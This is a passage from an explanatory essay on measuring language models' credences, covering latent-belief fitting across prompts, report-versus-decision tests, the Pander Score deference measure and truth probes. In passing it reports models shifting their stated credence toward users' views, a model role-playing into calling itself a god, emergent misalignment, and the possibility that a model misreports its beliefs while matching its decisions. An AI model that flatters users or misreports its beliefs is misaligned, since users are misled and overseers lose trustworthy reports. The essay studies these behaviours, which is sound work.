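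Training could make the weights a better candidate. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if developers removed every persona except the assistant, the model-persona view would give each model exactly one mind. We would still need a rule, because the same assistant can say 0.73 in one conversation and 0.85 in another.

### Choosing a bearer by purpose

There may be no single correct bearer of the credence. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously and cite Jones and colleagues, who argue that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* is pragmatic about the intentional stance, Dennett's term for predicting something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Its author had mostly assumed that the stance applies to a single chat, but recognises that others apply it to a predictor, a simulator, an instance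 or a thread.

The purpose of measuring a credence often suggests whose credence to measure and how. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the credence of the conversation she is in, so it is better to ask in a copy of that conversation than in a new one. A company that wants to know whether retraining changed its model's view of the lake needs to compare the old and new weights in the same contexts. If it wants to describe how its assistant normally answers, the default context is the natural choice. If the credence in a claim is 0.99 in every context, no choice is needed.

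Choosing a bearer to suit a purpose doesn't settle what that bearer's credence is, and it isn't always fair. Suppose the fact-checker tells a customer that Lake Baikal probably holds less water than the Great Lakes, and the customer accuses the company's model of lying. The company would benefit from treating the fact-checker as a separate believer with a sincere credence of 0.40 that Baikal holds more, while the customer would rather attribute the statement to an assistant whose private credence was 0.73. They need a reason for choosing that doesn't depend on who benefits, such as which attribution better predicts how the fact-checker bets.

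## Inferring one credence from many prompts or from internal activations

A researcher can question a model in many contexts, instead of trying to choose the right one, and look for something that stays the same. If one number explains most of the model's answers and behavior concerning Lake Baikal, she has some reason to call it the model's credence, even if no single prompt reveals it exactly. She can look for that number in the model's outputs or in its internal activations.

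### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's latent belief is a number of this kind, inferred only from the model's outputs. Their cases come from three fields, and each case contains one unknown yes-or-no fact. The kidney cases are profiles of people in a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and salt intake. The Werewolf cases are transcripts of games between language models, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. In the third field, the model reads about two conditions of a survey experiment and judges whether the first produced the higher average response.

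In three of the sixteen prompts about each case, the model must state how likely that fact is, using a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges of probability. In the other thirteen, it must make a decision. One of these is a simple choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve form four sets of three, and the prompts in a set should all lead to the same choice. In one set, the first prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. In the second, missing a sick patient is described as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third is a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1).

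Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the model's answers about a case. Writing logit(x) for the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)), their rule for decision j is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z).

Because βⱼ must be positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and αⱼ helps to set the point at which the model switches. Suppose that α is 1.39 and β is 2 for the prompt with the 33.3 per cent threshold. The model then recommends screening with probability 0.2 when z is 0.2, 0.5 when z is one third, and 0.8 when z is 0.5, so it switches gradually around the threshold it was given.

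The test is meaningful only if the rule is simple because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single real number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is flexible enough. Under their rule, z can explain the answers only if the answers rise and fall together. They also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers per case, but neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

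They fitted the rule on some of the cases and tested it on others. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, counting only pairs that the language model treated differently. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weak ones.

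The capable models stayed predictable in harder tests. Smolin and Wilder could fit the rule on thresholds and error costs and then predict bets, or fit it on two fields and predict decisions in the third. These results would be hard to explain if each prompt produced its own unrelated opinion. However, a model can pass with a badly founded opinion, because the test only measures whether the opinion is the same across prompts. All sixteen prompts contain the same profile, so a model that reacted only to the patient's age would also score well, since age would be the basis of its opinion in every prompt.

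In the best models, a direct request for a number recovers over 90 per cent of this predictive power, as measured by the ratio

(concordance from the number alone − 0.5) / (concordance from all the other answers − 0.5).

If the number alone scored 0.88 and the other answers scored 0.92, the share would be 0.38/0.42, or about 90 per cent. A share that high is good evidence that a direct question can be a reliable measure if it asks for a probability. The study did not examine the yes-or-no ratio.

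### A shared order without a shared level

The sixteen prompts vary the task but keep the same speaker. Suppose the researcher added the sceptical fact-checker from the Lake Baikal example, whose instructions divided the odds of every claim by four. A credence of 0.90 would become 0.69, 0.73 would become 0.40, and 0.20 would become 0.06. The order of the claims wouldn't change, so the statistical model could fit the fact-checker's decisions with different values of α, and the same z would predict them as well as it predicts the assistant's.

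So even a very high concordance across characters wouldn't show whether the credence about Lake Baikal is 0.73 or 0.40. Smolin and Wilder's model takes its level from the direct report. If they had used the fact-checker's report instead, every z would be lower and every α would change to compensate, so the predicted decisions would be the same. The contexts share a ranking of claims, but the numbers attached to that ranking still come from a prompt that someone chose.

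Bets give some independent evidence of the level, since the strongest model switched close to the odds in its instructions. But a fact-checker that bet in line with its own 0.40 would have equal support for that number. The question would be easier if the character changed the ranking of claims. A sceptic who doubts surprising claims but accepts dull ones would rank some claims differently from the assistant, so a single z would predict the two poorly.

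### After the model has reasoned

A model can also give different probabilities for an identical prompt, because it may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder measured this with a branching test on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked each model to reason about how likely the unknown fact was, without asking for a number, and collected five reasoning texts for each of 30 cases per field. The model then continued from each text five separate times and stated a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and field.

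Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike. To measure how much more, Smolin and Wilder computed

variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

for answers about the same case. The result was typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had followed. This is a share and not an amount. If a model's answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 0.04, differences between reasoning texts would contribute about 0.03. If the standard deviation were 0.20, they would contribute about 0.14.

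In a second version, the researchers collected twenty reasoning texts per case and put all sixteen prompts after each one. They then predicted a model's decisions from the likelihood answers it gave after either the same text or a different text about the same patient. Answers after a different text were usually still useful, but answers after the same text generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better. Smolin and Wilder take this as a reason to sometimes attribute beliefs to a particular instance of a model, which is one of the possible holders of the credence.

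It is also a reason not to rely on a single answer to the plain question. Suppose the researcher asks about Lake Baikal five times and gets 0.73, 0.60, 0.81, 0.70 and 0.66. The average, 0.70, is a fair estimate of the model's typical answer, but if a user gets the second answer, the model may act on 0.60 for the rest of that conversation. Strong models may be steadier, but the branching test didn't include either GPT-5.6 model from the main experiment.

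The same comparison would work for characters. The researcher could infer z from the assistant's answers, use it to predict the fact-checker's decisions, and compare those predictions with ones based on a z inferred from the fact-checker's own answers. To test whether the credences match in level as well as order, she would have to keep α and β fixed at the assistant's values. If the assistant's z predicted the fact-checker's bets just as well under that restriction, the 0.40 would seem to reflect a way of speaking rather than a different credence.

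### Testing a report against decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the probability a model reports could be the belief behind its decisions. They ran GPT-5 (at two reasoning levels), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. Two tasks used real records on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. Each model reported a probability in one context and, in another, could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

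Economists often pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, so that honesty is in their interest. Nobody can do this convincingly with a language model, and nobody knows what the model values. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that a belief should meet whatever the model wants. If p is the reported probability, a the decision and θ the true diagnosis, the first condition is

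P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p).

Under the first condition, the model's decision adds no information beyond its report. Under the second, a higher reported probability of illness should move the model towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that the data meet both conditions exactly when a roughly rational decision-maker, whose choices may be partly random, could hold the reported belief and behave in the same way.

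All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first condition. The failures were modest for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5, where adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent. For Llama, the average reduction was 15 per cent. Nine combinations clearly passed the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one, Llama on the fever task, failed it.

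Yamin and colleagues describe a rational agent that fails the first condition as knowing more than it says. A more ordinary explanation for small failures is that a model's reports vary from run to run. Each report is then an imprecise reading of the model's belief, and so is each decision. Two imprecise readings usually contain more information than one, so the decision would add information to the report even if the model were entirely candid. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. They ran a similar check with z in place of a single report, and for highly capable models the remaining dependence averaged less than 5 per cent in relative terms. But they used other models and tasks, and they inferred z partly from the decision they were testing, which would make the dependence smaller.

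Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reported probabilities obeyed the law of total probability for some further fact about the patient. Their errors were typically much larger than those of a standard statistical method. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. So a reported probability can help predict what a model will do without being part of a coherent set of credences.

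Even a perfect result would not have proved that a model believes what it reports, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its belief and choose its decisions to match. Yamin and colleagues describe passing the test as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving the belief.

### Inferring a credence from advice

*Pander Score* varies what the user seems to think, which the other two studies hold fixed. It covers 349 claims, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers substantially more anxious and depressed. For each claim, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 32 user messages, some of which take the claim for granted while others doubt it. The researchers sent the messages to 18 models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash then estimated, from each reply, what someone who said this would consider a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. The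 researchers averaged the two estimates, but dropped the reply if they differed by more than 0.2.

The judges rated the user's message in the same way. If v is the credence the user seems to have and c the credence the model expresses, the researchers fit a line for each claim:

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v).

The score is the average β multiplied by 100, so it measures how far a model follows its users. The researchers use α only to allow for differences between claims, but it could also be the credence that stays the same from user to user. When v is 0.5, logit(v) is zero, so α gives the credence the model expresses to someone who leans neither way.

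Suppose that credence is 0.73 for Lake Baikal. Claude Fable 5 had an average β of about 0.01 in conversation, so it would express nearly the same credence to every user. GLM-5.2, the most deferential of the current flagship models, had a β of 0.28. It would express 0.83 to a user who seemed 90 per cent sure of the claim and 0.59 to one who seemed 10 per cent sure. When users assigned a task instead of asking a question, β rose to 0.19 for Claude and 0.70 for GLM. With the same α, GLM would then express 0.93 to the first user and 0.37 to the second. The researchers had kept only tasks where the user seemed to need an accurate answer, which makes it harder to excuse these shifts as ordinary compliance.

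The value of α could also differ between conversations and tasks, so a neutral user doesn't fully determine the context. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher who infers a credence from many prompts therefore still has to choose which prompts to include, and that choice affects the result.

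The judges seem able to recover a credence from ordinary prose. The researchers chose 100 claims that ranged from plainly false to plainly true, with uncertain ones in between, and the median credence across 32 replies fell in the expected range 96.5 per cent of the time. When the judges rated the same reply for a claim and for its negation, the sum of the two credences differed from 1 by 0.029 on average. This tests how consistently the judges read a reply, not whether the model would express consistent credences in separate replies. Because the method is designed to measure the support a reply expresses, it would score an insincere reply as if it were sincere.

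### Truth probes

Internal activity might reveal a belief that a model's answers conceal. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argued for examining models' internals because researchers had little behavioural evidence but could inspect and edit every number in the network. Behavioural evidence has since improved, though insincere answers remain a problem. The strong models in Smolin and Wilder's study behave more consistently than Herrmann and Levinstein might have expected.

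To build a truth probe, a researcher runs many sentences through the network that she knows to be true or false. At a chosen layer she records the activity h, a list of thousands of numbers. She then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. If the sentence about Lake Baikal gives w·h + b = 1, the probe's output is 0.73.

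The researcher needs further evidence before treating that 0.73 as a credence. If she doubled w and b, the probe would classify every sentence as before, but its output for Lake Baikal would be 0.88. If she halved them, it would be 0.62. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, note that for one common type of probe, only the size of the weights affects how confident the output is. That size depends on how the researcher trains the probe. Like z, a probe is therefore much better at ranking claims than at giving the level of credence in each.

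The direction may also correspond to something other than truth. Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that these also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe could pick up any of these properties. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to another team's set of common facts in earlier work, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

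Schouten and colleagues tested how context affects probes on Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now old models. They gave the model a hypothesis such as "The children are wet", either alone or after a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water". The relevant premise should raise the probe's output. In other versions they replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or with random characters, which should leave the output where it was. They measured the error as

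|output after irrelevant text − output with no premise| / |output after the relevant premise − output with no premise|.

Random characters should not affect a probe's output, but in probes trained on sentences without any context, they often moved it about as far as real evidence did (an error close to 1). One such probe on Llama 2 7B was 93 per cent accurate on science questions and still had an error of 1.04 for random characters. When the training data included premises, the best probe of the same type had an error of 0.52.

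Schouten and colleagues also found evidence that these directions play some part in how the network draws inferences, even though irrelevant text disturbs them. They edited Llama 2 13B's activations along the probe's direction to make a premise look less true. The probe's output then fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted it.

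### Directions that flip during a conversation

A longer context can reverse the reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed "yes" or "no" after a question, and found a direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. After that, incorrect answers scored as more factual than correct ones along the same direction.

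That direction might have represented which answer the model was supposed to give, since post-training usually makes this the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new direction on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to separate true from false under both. They used it to follow the model through two conversations, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. For each question they computed

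margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer,

and added up the margins over a set of questions. The total stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. For questions about the subject of the conversation, it became negative.

The model's answers changed similarly. In the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts, but from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. This result is easier to interpret than the one about consciousness, where the researchers had to count a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer.

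In both conversations, the researchers had replayed text from elsewhere as though Gemma had written it. A conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. When they used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma switched sides, but a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit role play better than a change of belief. If they are right, the probe indicates what is true according to whoever the model is currently speaking as, and the researcher must again choose a speaker.

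The 27-billion-parameter Gemma shifted most, the 12-billion version somewhat less, and the 4-billion version hardly at all. Lampinen and colleagues caution that they used only a few conversations and didn't show that the direction causes the answers.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives more support to the idea that a model has beliefs separate from the role it plays. When researchers used prompts, examples and fine-tuning to make models speak as historical figures, the readings of truth probes barely changed. Deeper character training did shift the readings, most clearly in the larger model. The largest and broadest shifts came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model malicious in general.

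The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gemma's readings for general facts also stayed stable through its conversations, and only readings about the conversations' topics reversed. On this evidence, a one-line instruction to be a sceptical fact-checker would probably leave the internal reading for Lake Baikal unchanged, and the fact-checker's 0.40 would reflect the assigned role rather than the model's own credence. The effect of the long, friendly conversation is harder to predict because, although it assigns no role, it is about the lake, and the model's replies have matched the user's enthusiasm for many turns.

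Some of the apparent stability of probes may come from the way researchers test them. von Klinski and colleagues point out that in many datasets the system prompt alone reveals which responses are truthful, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, they placed both a truthful response and a false one after the same prompt, which asked for a character with false beliefs. Many probes then failed to tell the responses apart. Because the truthful responses came from the default assistant, the test can show whether the assistant's view remains detectable while the model plays another character, but it assumes that the assistant's view is the one to look for.

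### What an invariant representation would need

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences and different wordings, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output. Each requirement is a matter of degree. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every subject. A representation would not be uniform if the same direction marked true sentences about cities and false sentences about numbers, because a researcher would have to know the subject to interpret the reading.

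Lampinen and colleagues found a failure of this kind, except that the meaning of the direction changed with the conversation instead of the subject. Herrmann and Levinstein stop short of requiring stability over time. They wrote about beliefs at a single moment and left open how a model's beliefs at different points in a conversation should relate to each other. But anyone who hopes to find a credence that doesn't depend on context needs to extend uniformity from subjects to contexts. If h(p, c) is the network's activity for a claim p in context c, and d is a decoder fixed in advance, then

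d(h(p, c₁)) = d(h(p, c₂))

whenever the two contexts contain the same evidence about p. When one contains more evidence, the reading should move by as much as the evidence warrants. A reading that never moved would be no better than one that moved at random, because a model that learns of a new survey of Lake Baikal ought to change its mind.

The researcher can test a decoder without first deciding, for every context, whether it contains evidence. She could use clear cases, such as random characters, which are not evidence about a lake, and a reliable table of lake volumes, which is. If the decoder passed, she could apply it to the fact-checker's prompt and the friendly conversation. If its reading then stayed at the assistant's level under the fact-checker's prompt, that would be good evidence that the model's credence hadn't changed. None of the probes that Schouten and colleagues tried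 would pass, since random characters affected them all.

Better methods might help. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, so a representation that looks disorderly to a simple probe could count as uniform once researchers know where to look. They mention evidence that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers. If researchers understood how a conversation reverses the direction, they could also correct for it. The risk is that a decoder that can learn a new direction for every conversation can be made to output 0.73 in all of them, which is why Smolin and Wilder kept their rule simple. To be credible, such a decoder would have to predict something its designers hadn't fitted it to, such as whether the model accepts a bet.

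There may be no representation that meets these standards, in which case Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less helpful to say that the model has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular internal state. On their approach, it is useful to say that a model has a belief if its decisions all follow one number, even if no single direction in its activity matches that number. Their study and Lampinen and colleagues' both used Gemma 3 27B, so a researcher could compare the two approaches directly. She could infer z from the model's bets and ratings about chakras at the start and end of the conversation, and check whether z changes when the direction flips.
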